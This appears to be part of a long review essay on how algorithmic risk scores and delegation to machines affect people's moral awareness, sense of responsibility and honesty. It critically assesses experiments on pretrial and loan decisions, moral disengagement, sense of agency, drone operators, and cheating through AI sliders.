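To separate these explanations, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 laypeople in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. About half decided whether to detain or release defendants before trial. The others decided whether to approve government home-improvement loans, meant for people on low incomes who can't borrow affordably from banks. The instructions explained the aims that compete with reducing risk, such as protecting defendants' liberty. Half the participants in each group saw a risk score but no recommended decision.

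In each setting, three-quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, and the rest estimated risk for 40 people. Green and Chen kept the tasks separate because asking the deciders about risk would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk the deciders perceived, and compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

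| Perceived risk | Chance of detention: no score, score shown | Chance of loan rejection: no score, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6%, 4.7% | 2.8%, 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1%, 21.8% | 8.7%, 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4%, 61.1% | 23.9%, 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0%, 89.8% | 50.8%, 75.3% |

These figures come from a statistical model that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions. In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the score were more lenient towards low-risk defendants and harsher towards high-risk ones. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, but Green and Chen's simulations suggest that the changed weighting widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

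In the loans setting, participants who saw the score were more likely to reject an applicant at every level of perceived risk. The score lowered their average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%. In the simulations, it would have fallen to 14.9% if only the estimates had changed.

Participants didn't seem to notice any change in their priorities. Afterwards, they divided 100 points among the considerations that ought to guide a decision-maker. In the loans setting, those who had seen the score gave 39 points to the applicant's likelihood of paying, and the others gave it 41, but the difference was not reliable. Those who had seen the score were less supportive of basing decisions on risk. This fits bounded ethicality, since their conduct changed without a matching change in their stated values. But Green and Chen didn't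 measure moral awareness, and someone can give an aim less weight while knowing that it is an ethical one.

Participants may instead have trusted their estimates more after seeing the score, and so had good reason to act on them. This could explain why pretrial decisions became more extreme in both directions. Green and Chen reject this explanation because loan denials rose even at the lowest levels of risk, and because participants who saw the score didn't report more confidence.

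A more serious problem is that the loan deciders may have paid less attention to the score than the estimators, who could earn up to an extra dollar for accuracy and so had more reason to follow it. If the deciders largely ignored the score, their rejection rate would have stayed about the same, as it did. They would then look unusually cautious only because Green and Chen matched their decisions to the estimators' lower risk estimates. Green and Chen reply that almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell became more likely to be rejected, and that a weaker response to the score couldn't push decisions in the opposite direction. But if the score had little effect on the deciders, chance alone could produce a roughly even split. Rejections did tend to fall more for applicants whose estimated risk fell more, so the deciders didn't ignore the score completely. The experiment is good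 evidence that better predictions need not lead to the decisions one would expect from them, and weaker evidence that the loan deciders came to care more about risk.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that overlooked design choices can affect the results of online studies of these tools, making them hard to generalise. Working judges also have their own aims, and in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

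### Cases that nobody sees whole

Bauman's long chain of small tasks now includes the people who build and configure the tool. Suppose an analyst at a software company chooses "any irregularity" as the target because the records contain too few proven frauds to train a model on. An engineer trains the most accurate model she can. A manager sets the cut-off to flag as many files as the staff can handle, and the benefits officer checks that the flagged file contains nothing that contradicts the score. A family then loses its income because it forgot to send a payslip. Each person can give a sensible reason for her part, but none of them decided that forgetting a payslip should have this consequence.

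Of the four, only the officer has the family's file, but she may know nothing about the target or the cut-off. The analyst knows what the score means but never meets a claimant. Someone would have to combine their knowledge to see the ethical problem, and nobody's job requires it.

Issa, Petani and Glavas (2026) argue in *Agentic Loafing* that clinicians are handing decision-making authority to AI systems and risk becoming "mere validators" of the outputs. A guest on one podcast they analysed said that when a screening tool is usually right, people end up thinking, "Great. Tick, tick, tick". They attribute this shift to a work culture that rewards speed, the separation of responsibility between parts of an organisation, and the legitimacy that numbers give to a decision.

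The evidence for this account is 11 podcast episodes and eight reports and articles. They show how people who work on medical AI talk about the danger, but not how often clinicians give in to it. Issa and colleagues cite one measured result, from a study by Lee and Tok, in which health professionals' accuracy fell from 71% to 66% when they used a system that displayed numerical confidence scores. This suggests that the professionals deferred too much to the system, but we can't tell from it whether they overlooked an ethical question.

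### Repetition and lost practice

Habituation is the gradual weakening of a response to something harmless that keeps happening, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In *Algorithmic Habituation*, Mladin, Rad and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to AI. Users who repeatedly see similar outputs recognise the pattern, come to expect it, and put less effort into each new output. They distinguish cognitive, decisional, creative and moral forms. They present habituation as a slow process that can contribute to automation bias, though they accept that it can also make people more efficient.

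Suppose, using invented numbers, that one recommendation in twenty is wrong and that a quick look at the file reveals a quarter of the mistakes. An officer who handles forty files a day will then find about one mistake every two days, or one in every eighty files. If nothing else rewards her for looking, she may well look less carefully after a year.

Mladin and colleagues offer a theory and propose ways to test it, but present no new data. Comparing new officers with experienced ones would not be enough, because experience also teaches people when a tool is reliable. Faster approval, including rapid sign-off of insurance claims, could reflect learning, boredom or both. People also get used to paper files, so the comparison would have to include officers who work without scores.

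Moral deskilling is a possible longer-term result. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea in 2015 by analogy with craft skills that workers lose when machines take over the work. On this view, judging what a situation requires is a skill that people keep by practising. An officer who has confirmed recommendations for ten years might struggle to weigh a family's hardship even without the tool, whereas an officer whose moral awareness had merely faded could recover it once reminded of the family.

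In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) reviewed 45 publications and listed moral deskilling among the possible effects on society. The literature also contains the opposite claim, that these systems can improve deliberation by pointing out morally relevant factors. Poszler and Lange suggest the effect depends partly on whether a system guides people through the decision process or steers them towards an outcome. A tool that recommends suspension is closer to the second type.

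There is little evidence on whether AI erodes skills, even outside ethics. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, found 584 empirical papers on harms to thinking, but only 21 concerned AI. Those papers relied heavily on self-reports and mostly examined abilities such as critical thinking and creativity. The reviewers looked specifically for harms, so their collection can't show the overall effect of AI, and they describe the erosion of higher-order thinking as a hypothesis. Moral deskilling is a reasonable extension of what we know about practice and skill, but it has not been established as an effect of system outputs.

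### When a score draws attention to an ethical issue

In at least one experiment, people who saw a score were less willing to choose the unethical option. Domin and Klawitter (2025), in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers’ Ethical Decision-Making*, recruited online 1,100 people with management experience and analysed the answers of 955. Participants imagined deciding whether to let a client use an AI system that their company had spent considerable time and money developing. Some read that the system had "too much ethical risk" and that company policy ruled out such systems. Others read that it had a 25% risk score, representing potential ethical risk, and that company policy ruled out anything above 20%.

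Participants who saw the score rated their likelihood of allowing the system at an average of 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.65 for the others. The difference is statistically clear but modest, about 0.3 standard deviations.

The explanation may be that this score measured the ethical problem itself. Green and Chen's loan tool measured the chance of default but not the good that a loan might do. If people give more weight to whatever a displayed number measures, a risk score could make an officer give more weight to risk, and a hardship score could do the same for hardship.

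Responses to Domin and Klawitter's later questions were consistent with this. When participants considered another system with a score of 25% and no stated use, their average likelihood of allowing it was 3.72. The average was 2.70 when they learned of a concern about human rights and fairness, but 3.49 when the concern was transparency. Domin and Klawitter report no test of these differences, and participants answered the questions one after another, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

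The main comparison also has weaknesses. Participants who saw the score were also given a precise limit, so the effect may have come from that clear rule. Only these participants had to confirm that they had noticed the score, and Domin and Klawitter excluded people who failed such checks, so the group that saw the score may have been more attentive. The decisions were hypothetical, and people tend to predict that they will behave better than they do. Domin works at IBM, which sells software for managing AI risk. The study also received support from a technology ethics lab that IBM funds jointly with the University of Notre Dame. The result may still be correct, but it needs an independent replication that gives both groups the same limit.

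Two smaller studies add only weak support. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people rated their own plans for assessing AI risks higher after using a tool designed to help with the task. They also rated themselves higher on "risk awareness", which meant considering the assessment's limitations. In *RiskRAG* (2025), AI developers and media professionals became less confident in their decisions after reading reports on the risks of AI models. They may have lost confidence because they noticed problems, or because they found the reports confusing.

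Even if Domin and Klawitter's result holds up, the managers may have been obeying a rule without thinking about whom the system could hurt. Telling them that the system would screen students, job applicants or people claiming government benefits made no reliable difference to their answers. Nobody in the experiment saw a score of 19%, just under the limit, so we don't know whether such a score would have made managers less concerned about harm than no score.

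## How felt responsibility moves from the person to the system

The third step of the claim is that the output changes who feels responsible. A manager who rejects an AI system because its score is over a company limit can tell herself that the policy made the decision. A benefits officer can think the same about a recommendation to suspend a payment.

### How people switch off self-blame

In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argues that people refrain from harming others largely because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. This restraint works only when something activates it, so two people with the same moral standards can behave very differently. He cites research in which adolescents who differed widely in delinquency held much the same moral values in the abstract.

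Bandura describes eight ways people avoid condemning themselves for a harmful act. They can justify the act with a worthy purpose, give it a milder name or compare it with something worse. They can obscure their own part in it by displacing responsibility onto an authority or diffusing it among a group. They can also disregard the consequences, dehumanise the victims or blame them. Displacement, diffusion and disregard of consequences seem to fit system outputs best, because a tool can look like an authority, it adds a contributor to the decision, and its output may leave out the people affected.

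Displacement means treating one's own act as an authority's. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test, and the experimenter said he took full responsibility. An officer who displaces responsibility would think, "The system suspended them." To detect this, researchers could give two groups of officers the same facts but tell one group that the department's system recommended suspension. If that group felt less responsible for the suspension but knew just as much about the harm, displacement would be a good explanation.

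The parallel with Milgram is imperfect, because nobody tells the officer that the software will take responsibility, and software can't take responsibility. Bandura accepts that authorities outside the laboratory rarely take responsibility so openly, and says that they usually encourage harmful conduct indirectly. A manager who counts closed files and asks questions only about overrides might be encouraging it without meaning to.

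Bandura also distinguishes a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions. He writes that the most useful functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no accountability for those effects. A conscientious officer who meets every deadline might therefore say in a survey that she takes great responsibility for her work. Researchers would have to ask separately whether she feels responsible for what happens to the family.

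Diffusion means spreading responsibility so widely that nobody feels much of it. The officer might think, "I only check the file. Other people built the model, and there's an appeal if it's wrong." Bandura, like Bauman, blames the division of work into small tasks. He quotes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions and insisted that he wasn't the executioner. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but in the end it was "just another job". In the benefits office, the sign of diffusion would be the officer feeling less responsible as more people and tools contributed to the decision, even if the effect of her own click stayed the same.

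An officer who disregards the consequences might assume that the family has savings or that someone will correct any mistake before the rent is due, or she might not think about the consequences at all. She would then underestimate the hardship or remember little about it. Showing her the hardship should also change her decisions, even if it didn't change her view of who was responsible. Bandura cites a 1970 experiment by Tilker as evidence that a strong sense of responsibility does little to restrain people who can't see the harm they inflict. If this is right, convincing officers that each decision is theirs might not be enough.

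Much of Bandura's evidence comes from obedience experiments and from accounts of massacres, terrorism and the arms trade. He also studied individual differences, and reports that children who readily disengage feel little guilt about harming others. None of this evidence involved people making decisions with the help of software.

### The moral buffer

Cummings made the connection with software in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which deals mainly with military systems but extends the argument to medicine and emergency response. In her account, a moral buffer is an extra layer, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who is responsible for an action. She describes it as a conduit for moral disengagement. The buffer is therefore a feature of the tool and how people use it, and disengagement is its possible effect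 on the person.

Remoteness is one source of the buffer. Cummings discusses missiles that can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away, and newer weapons that an operator can redirect in flight within minutes. She draws on the military historian Dave Grossman, who argues that the farther soldiers are from the enemy, the less they resist killing, and that screens and thermal sights add a "mechanical" distance.

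Cummings also cites Milgram, reporting that 70% of participants refused to give the shocks when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when they couldn't. In Milgram's own results, the 70% comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. When he was in the same room but they didn't have to touch him, 60% refused to continue to the highest shock. These results still support her point, but physical contact accounts for part of the gap.

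The other source is the interface's perceived authority. Cummings suggests that people can treat a computer as an independent agent without realising it, especially when it acts on its own and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots ask of their flight systems, "What is it doing?" She also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Economists who describe what appear to be the same interviews report that 83% attributed some form of agency to the computer, but only 21%, or about six students, held it morally responsible. Blaming a computer for an error also doesn't necessarily make people feel less responsible for their own acts.

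Cummings's best civilian example is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a critically ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. She worries that overworked staff who have seen it make many accurate recommendations will start to follow it by default, and that a doctor could then think the computer had decided to end life support. Doctors also have reason to be careful because the tool is generally seen as good at predicting outcomes for groups of patients but not for individuals, and they have to decide about an individual.

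A less obvious example is a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings thought such a friendly figure could make it easier to feel detached while planning an attack that would kill people. She doesn't report that any planner felt this way.

Cummings's article is an argument and contains no new data. She claims that automation makes people feel less accountable, but the experiments on automation that she cites did not measure this. In one, 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated instructions, although they could have checked them against other information. This is automation bias, and people who trust a tool too much may still feel fully responsible. In another, people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulation made fewer such errors. This shows that making people more accountable can reduce deference to automation, which is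 a different effect from the one she claims.

### Measuring the feeling of having caused something

When researchers ask people how responsible they feel, the answers may be attempts to look good or avoid blame. Psychologists who study the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action and its effect, therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People judge the interval between a movement and its effect to be shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary.

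Suppose that pressing a key produces a tone 500 milliseconds later. A woman judges the interval to be 480 milliseconds when a magnetic pulse to her brain makes her finger press the key, and 400 when she chooses to press it. The difference, 80 milliseconds, is the binding. If she judges the interval to be 450 when a computer tells her which key to press, the binding falls to 30, and researchers would infer a weaker sense of agency. Many experiments leave out the involuntary movement and compare only the other two judgments, which differ here by 50 milliseconds.

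Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method with a simulated aircraft. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a flight and had to avoid other planes. The computer always detected the danger. In the least automated version, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the more automated versions, the computer chose the heading, chose and set it, or did everything while participants watched. After each manoeuvre, participants judged how long it took for a message to tell them whether they had avoided the other plane.

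As the computer did more, participants judged the interval to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause of the manoeuvre. Within individuals, the two measures were closely correlated. The effect on judged time appeared when the real delay was 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, but not 0.75 seconds.

The participants most relevant to a benefits office are those whose only task was to press the button after the computer had chosen and set the heading. They made the same movement as when they had chosen the heading themselves, so the movement can't explain the change. In the fully automated version, participants had no button to press and had to judge the interval from a light and a sound, which makes that version harder to compare.

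This is good evidence that automating the earlier parts of a decision can weaken the sense of agency in the last part. But the sample was small, and no one's welfare was at stake. The participants' ratings were also accurate in one sense, since they had contributed less. A lower sense of agency becomes a moral problem when it makes people feel less responsible than they are. The benefits officer does less work when a tool has assessed the file, but nothing happens to the family until she clicks.

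In experiments on obedience, the participant's action also harms someone. In Caspar, Christensen and colleagues' *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), participants could earn money by taking money from another person or giving them a painful electric shock. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. In the second experiment, participants judged the interval between pressing the key and hearing a tone to be 367 milliseconds on average when they chose and 426 when they followed orders. They also said they felt less responsible under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

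Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, asked whether people who give orders gain the sense of agency that people who follow orders lose. They tested 36 women in groups of three, excluding one from the analysis. Each took a turn as the agent who pressed the key, the commander and the person who received the shocks. The agent earned five cents for each shock, and the commander also earned five cents if she had ordered it.

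| Role | Average judged interval | Rated responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander watching the agent choose | 475 ms | not asked |

The agents' intervals lengthened under orders, but the commanders' intervals were about the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. On this measure, the agent's sense of agency didn't pass to the commander. In their ratings, however, commanders said they felt almost as responsible as free agents did. They also ordered slightly more shocks than they gave as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29.

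These results don't imply that responsibility is a fixed quantity, with whatever the officer loses going to someone else, although this section's title might suggest it. In the condition with orders, the agents' and commanders' ratings add up to more than 100%, and binding was weak for both. In the benefits office, the manager who set the cut-off might not feel that she suspended the family's payment either, especially since, unlike the commander, she never hears about the individual case.

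A recommendation differs from an order because the officer can refuse it, whereas the agents had no choice once the commander had spoken. The commander was also a person standing next to them. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that may be a closer comparison. People in it had a stronger sense of agency when they could choose among more alternatives. A screen that offers a single recommended action could likewise weaken the officer's sense of agency, although her real options would be unchanged. The effect of orders is also not entirely reliable, since they made no difference to binding on average in a later version of the task that people performed inside a brain scanner.

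Binding is also a very narrow measure, because it concerns an effect that follows within a second or two. A family may not learn about a suspended payment for days. An experiment could measure how closely the officer connects her click with the confirmation message, but not how closely she connects it with an unpaid rent bill.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

The economists Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested the idea in a game with 399 people, mostly students. A decider could choose an equal split that gave everyone €10 or a selfish option that gave the decider €12 and a passive recipient €2.

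Some participants decided alone. Others decided with a second person, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. A third group decided with a computer that chose the selfish split as often as a randomly selected person had in an earlier session. In this group, a human partner still received the money but had no say, so the same people could gain whether a person or a computer made the other decision. Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible and guiltier, and to choose less selfishly, with a computer than with a person, because a computer can't really share the blame.

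The results did not clearly support any of those predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with a computer partner rated their responsibility for the outcome 2.4 points lower than people with a human partner did, and their guilt 0.9 points higher. Neither difference was reliable. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among people who decided alone, but chance could explain these differences too. The one exception was that people felt about 19 points more responsible for their human partner's payment when the computer made that partner's decision.

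This result, which is often useful to sceptics of moral distancing, compares a computer with a person. It doesn't measure what happens when an office adds a tool to a decision that someone used to make alone. That requires comparing the computer group with people who had no partner. People who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible for the outcome than people with a human partner. Combining this difference with the earlier one suggests that they felt about 16 points more responsible than people with a computer partner. A computer may therefore reduce felt responsibility about as much as another person does.

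Lower felt responsibility did not clearly lead to less guilt or more selfish choices. Guilt was only about four points lower with a computer than without a partner, well within the range of chance. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on choices, because with about 61 deciders in each group it would reliably detect only a difference of around 25 percentage points. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an earlier, much smaller experiment in which 26% of people chose selfishly alone and 65% did so with a partner.

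The summary of the findings also changed between versions. A conference version that Strobel and Kirchkamp presented in 2017 reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". The abstract of the 2018 version reports no such effect, and neither does the journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019). Results differed across the three questions about responsibility, so the conclusion depends on which question one emphasises.

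The game also differs from a benefits office in that participants didn't know what their partner had chosen, which affects how much responsibility they should feel. If someone expected the computer to choose the selfish split half the time, her own selfish choice had an even chance of costing the recipient €8, or €4 on average. The officer sees the recommendation before she decides, so she knows that her click will stop the payment and can't tell herself that it might make no difference.

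People seem to behave differently around algorithms depending on how much their own choices matter. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's choices affected the training of an algorithm. When responsibility was more diffuse, people showed less concern for others, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. This applies less to the officer than to the people who supply a tool's training data, because they make many small choices that each have little effect on the final model.

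Other people may not accept a system's advice as an excuse. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), others saw people who made selfish decisions as more responsible when they had followed AI advice than when they had followed human advice, but punished them about equally.

### What remote operators see

Physical distance does not seem to weaken felt responsibility by itself. Drone crews can kill someone thousands of miles away through a screen and then go home to their families, yet some of them suffer moral injury, which means lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* quotes Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator, who said he had no fear but had been through "a soul-crushing experience".

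In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) finds many of his mechanisms of moral disengagement in the American drone programme. Personnel call successful strikes "touchdowns" and "jackpots", and officials pass responsibility up a long chain of command. Yet he reports that nearly half of drone operators experience high levels of stress. The Air Force blamed their workload, but Bandura thinks a more likely reason is that operators see the people they kill in close-up. He says images of dead women, children and other civilians haunted them, but they were not distraught about killing combatants, which they considered justified.

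The political ethicist Peter Lee replied that this looked more like moral engagement. In *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) describes eight months of research with British crews who flew Reaper drones against Islamic State. He watched strikes as they happened and interviewed 72 members of their community. One pilot told him that a crew may watch a man for weeks and learn when he eats and how he plays with his children. After the strike, they stay to see his wife and children react when someone brings them the body. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, and crews have regularly refused to fire when civilians might die. Sometimes this meant they watched friendly soldiers come under attack and could not help.

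Bandura replies in *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017) that people at war can be morally engaged in the mission but disengaged from the killing it requires. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test on drone crews, because a pilot's calm can be explained as disengagement and his distress as failed disengagement. Researchers would need to measure disengagement before a strike and see whether it predicted how crews acted and felt.

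Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews later work on remote operators and concludes that removing people from physical danger doesn't reliably give them moral or psychological distance. Displays that combine several sensors can even make operators feel closer to the people on the screen. Operators may feel powerless when a sensor fails at a critical moment. They may also feel remorse when they have broken no rule and no one holds them responsible, so felt responsibility can also exceed official responsibility.

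The evidence doesn't establish how common moral injury is among drone crews. Long shifts can cause high stress, and Lee's interviews don't compare drone crews with other military personnel. A pilot's distress after a strike can't show what he felt when he fired. But the refusals Lee describes happened before any harm, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that distance and a screen necessarily make people indifferent.

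Benefits officers are in almost the opposite position. An officer may live in the same town as the family, but she sees only a score and a few facts, and the file leaves her screen when she clicks. Bandura's idea of disregarded consequences fits her better than it fits a pilot who has watched a man's children for weeks. How much people see of those they affect may therefore matter more than physical distance.

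The pilots' distress may have another explanation. Longo cites the argument that soldiers in danger feel a kind of moral permission to kill, which operators lose because they are safe. On this view, the crews suffer partly because the killing is so one-sided, and what they see may matter less. Comparing crews who watch the aftermath with crews who leave as soon as the missile lands would help separate the explanations, because both groups are equally safe but only the crews who stay see the family.

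## How handing a task to a machine makes dishonesty easier

The last step of the claim is that people behave differently, which researchers can test by counting what people do. In one group of experiments, participants hand a machine a small task in which lying would earn them money. The participants give an instruction and the machine acts on it, which reverses the roles in the benefits office. The participants are therefore more like the manager who decides what the tool should aim for than the officer who confirms its output.

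### Why researchers use a die

In the die-roll game, a person sees a die roll and reports the result, and the payment depends only on the report. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants one US cent for each point they reported over ten rolls. Everyone saw the same results, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

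Reporting a six takes no more skill than reporting a one, and few people mistake a one for a six, so a report that is too high is almost certainly a lie. In the usual version, people roll the die in private, and researchers can detect lying only from a group's average, which should be about 3.5 if everyone is honest. Köbis and colleagues showed the rolls on a screen so they could check every report. People tend to be more honest in this version. Cheating in the game seems to reflect dishonesty outside the laboratory, since other researchers have found that it predicts fare dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

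### From a written rule to a slider

In their first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. People in one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to let a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently.

People in the rules group told the program what to report for each face of the die, so anyone who cheated had to specify, for example, that a one be reported as a six. People in the training-data group chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. People in the goal group set a seven-point slider that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the last three groups could choose to report the rolls themselves.

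| How people reported | Honest in study 1 (delegation compulsory) | Honest in study 2 (people who chose to delegate) |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, with no machine on offer | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% (67–81) | about 75% (67–84) |
| Through a choice of training data | about 50% (43–60) | about 50% (37–58) |
| Through a goal slider | about 15% (8–19) | about 15% (10–25) |

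The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The researchers had predicted that honesty would be lower with training data and the slider, but they hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules. Vagueness can't easily explain that drop, because people who wrote a dishonest rule had to spell out the lie. But they wrote the rule in advance and left the program to report the false number, which may have felt less like lying than entering it themselves after seeing the roll.

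About half the people in the second study chose to delegate, whichever method they had: 104 of 195 with rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the slider. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Most of those who used the slider cheated, though people don't seem to have sought it out for that purpose.

People who choose to delegate may differ from people who don't. For example, *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) found that people who kept a decision about sharing money gave less than agents who had been delegated the decision. But such differences can't explain the slider result. Of the 200 people who had the option of the slider, 99 delegated with it. If 85% of those 99 cheated, that is about 84 people. Even if the other 101 all reported honestly, 42% of the 200 cheated, compared with about 5% of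 those with no machine.

The number of dishonest options is a bigger problem for the comparison. Only one of the slider's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who clicked at random would have had a one-in-seven (14%) chance of choosing it, close to the observed rate. With training data, the chance of an honest choice would have been one in three. People who tend to avoid extremes would also have chosen settings near the middle of the slider, which counted as partial cheating.

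Random clicking can't fully explain the slider results, because it would have put only a sixth of the people who cheated with the slider at the "maximize profit" end. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press statement about the research, puts the share who cheated fully at between a third and a half. The slider clearly increased cheating, but some of the difference between 50% and 15% may come from the number of settings rather than from vagueness.

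### How vagueness helps people avoid knowing

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the "moral cost" of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. In an invented example, cheating earns 25 cents, and a person would give up m cents to avoid telling an open lie. If giving the instruction through an interface leaves only a fraction k of that discomfort, she cheats when 25 > k × m.

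Someone with an m of 40 stays honest when she has to write down each false number, because k is close to 1 and 40 is more than 25. If the slider halves her discomfort to 20, she cheats. Someone with an m of 20 would cheat even when reporting the rolls herself, and someone with an m of 60 would stay honest even with the slider. On this account, a vague interface changes the behaviour only of people who want the money but don't want to think of themselves as liars.

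A vague instruction might reduce the discomfort in two ways. First, the person doesn't know exactly what the machine will do. If she asks for profit, it might add one point to a few rolls or report ten sixes. Many people seem to welcome this kind of ignorance. In a 2007 experiment by the economists Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants could find out at no cost whether the option that paid them more also hurt another player. Many chose not to find out and took the higher-paying option.

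The second is euphemism, since "maximize profit" lets her ask for false reports without calling them lies. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues give the example of an Airbnb host who would never gather the neighbours to agree on higher rents but may readily use a pricing algorithm that has the same effect, perhaps even after reading about the risk.

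A manager in the benefits office could rely on either kind of vagueness. She might ask for a tool that "maximises recovered payments", even though she probably wouldn't write, "Stop the payments of families who forget a payslip." She also might not ask which families the tool will flag.

### What the machine does, and what the setting is called

Engelmann and colleagues tested the two kinds of vagueness separately in 2025, using the same slider for everyone. They analysed the choices of 788 people recruited online, in a 2 × 2 design that varied two factors independently to produce four groups.

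The first was whether people could see what each setting did. Half the participants saw a table of ten example rolls, what the program would report for each at the current setting, and the total it would report. That total was 35 at the honest setting and 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60 at the others. People could try as many settings as they liked before choosing one. The other half saw only the slider.

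The second was the labels on the ends of the slider. Half of each group saw "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and the rest saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", but the settings did the same things.

Showing people a table of what the program would do had no reliable effect on the setting they chose. On a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (full cheating), the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. People with the table did use it, trying an average of 7.5 settings compared with 2.8 for those without it, and afterwards they predicted the program's reports more accurately. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the table could have lowered the average setting by at most about a fifth of a point, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit.

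Changing the labels lowered the average setting by 1.24 points, from 4.80 to 3.56. Dividing this drop by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's choices varied, allows comparison with results on other scales. The standard deviations were 2.02 with the original labels and 2.27 with the moral ones. Combining them gives √((2.02² + 2.27²) / 2), or about 2.15, so the standardised difference is 1.24 / 2.15, or about 0.58. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

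People's choices clustered at the two ends and in the middle, so the share who chose each end is more informative than the difference of 0.58. With the moral labels, 30% chose full honesty, up from 11% with the original labels. The share who chose full cheating fell from 31% to 20%, and those 20% set a slider to "maximize cheating" for an extra 25 pence. If choices had followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.58 would mean that a randomly chosen person with the moral labels picked a more honest setting than a randomly chosen person with the original labels about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the labels made no difference.

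Honesty under the new labels was also far below the 95% that Köbis and colleagues found when people reported their own rolls. The two experiments recruited different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that naming the dishonesty in the labels reverses only a small part of the drop in honesty that the slider causes.

Engelmann and colleagues' follow-up questions come closer to measuring moral awareness than the counts of cheating do. People with the original labels cheated more but rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations more honest. They also thought it more permissible to choose a high setting. This fits ethical fading, but guilt was low in every group, and neither the labels nor the table changed it.

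The labels could have worked without making anyone notice anything new. A participant might reasonably think that researchers who offer a setting called "maximize profit" are happy for people to use it. Calling it "maximize cheating" clarifies the rules and removes that excuse. Participants may also have inferred from the new labels which choice the researchers hoped to see. Because both labels changed at once, we can't tell whether "honesty" attracted people or "cheating" put them off.

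Still, the result counts against a simple version of the idea that people cheat through machines because they don't know what the machines will do. These participants could see every false report in advance, and this didn't deter them. Raluca Rilla and Iyad Rahwan worked on both this experiment and the *Nature* paper by Köbis and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

### Delegating to other people

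People delegated awkward decisions to other people long before they could delegate them to machines. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decisions, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals who used agents could avoid refusing anyone money themselves by hiring an agent who would do it.

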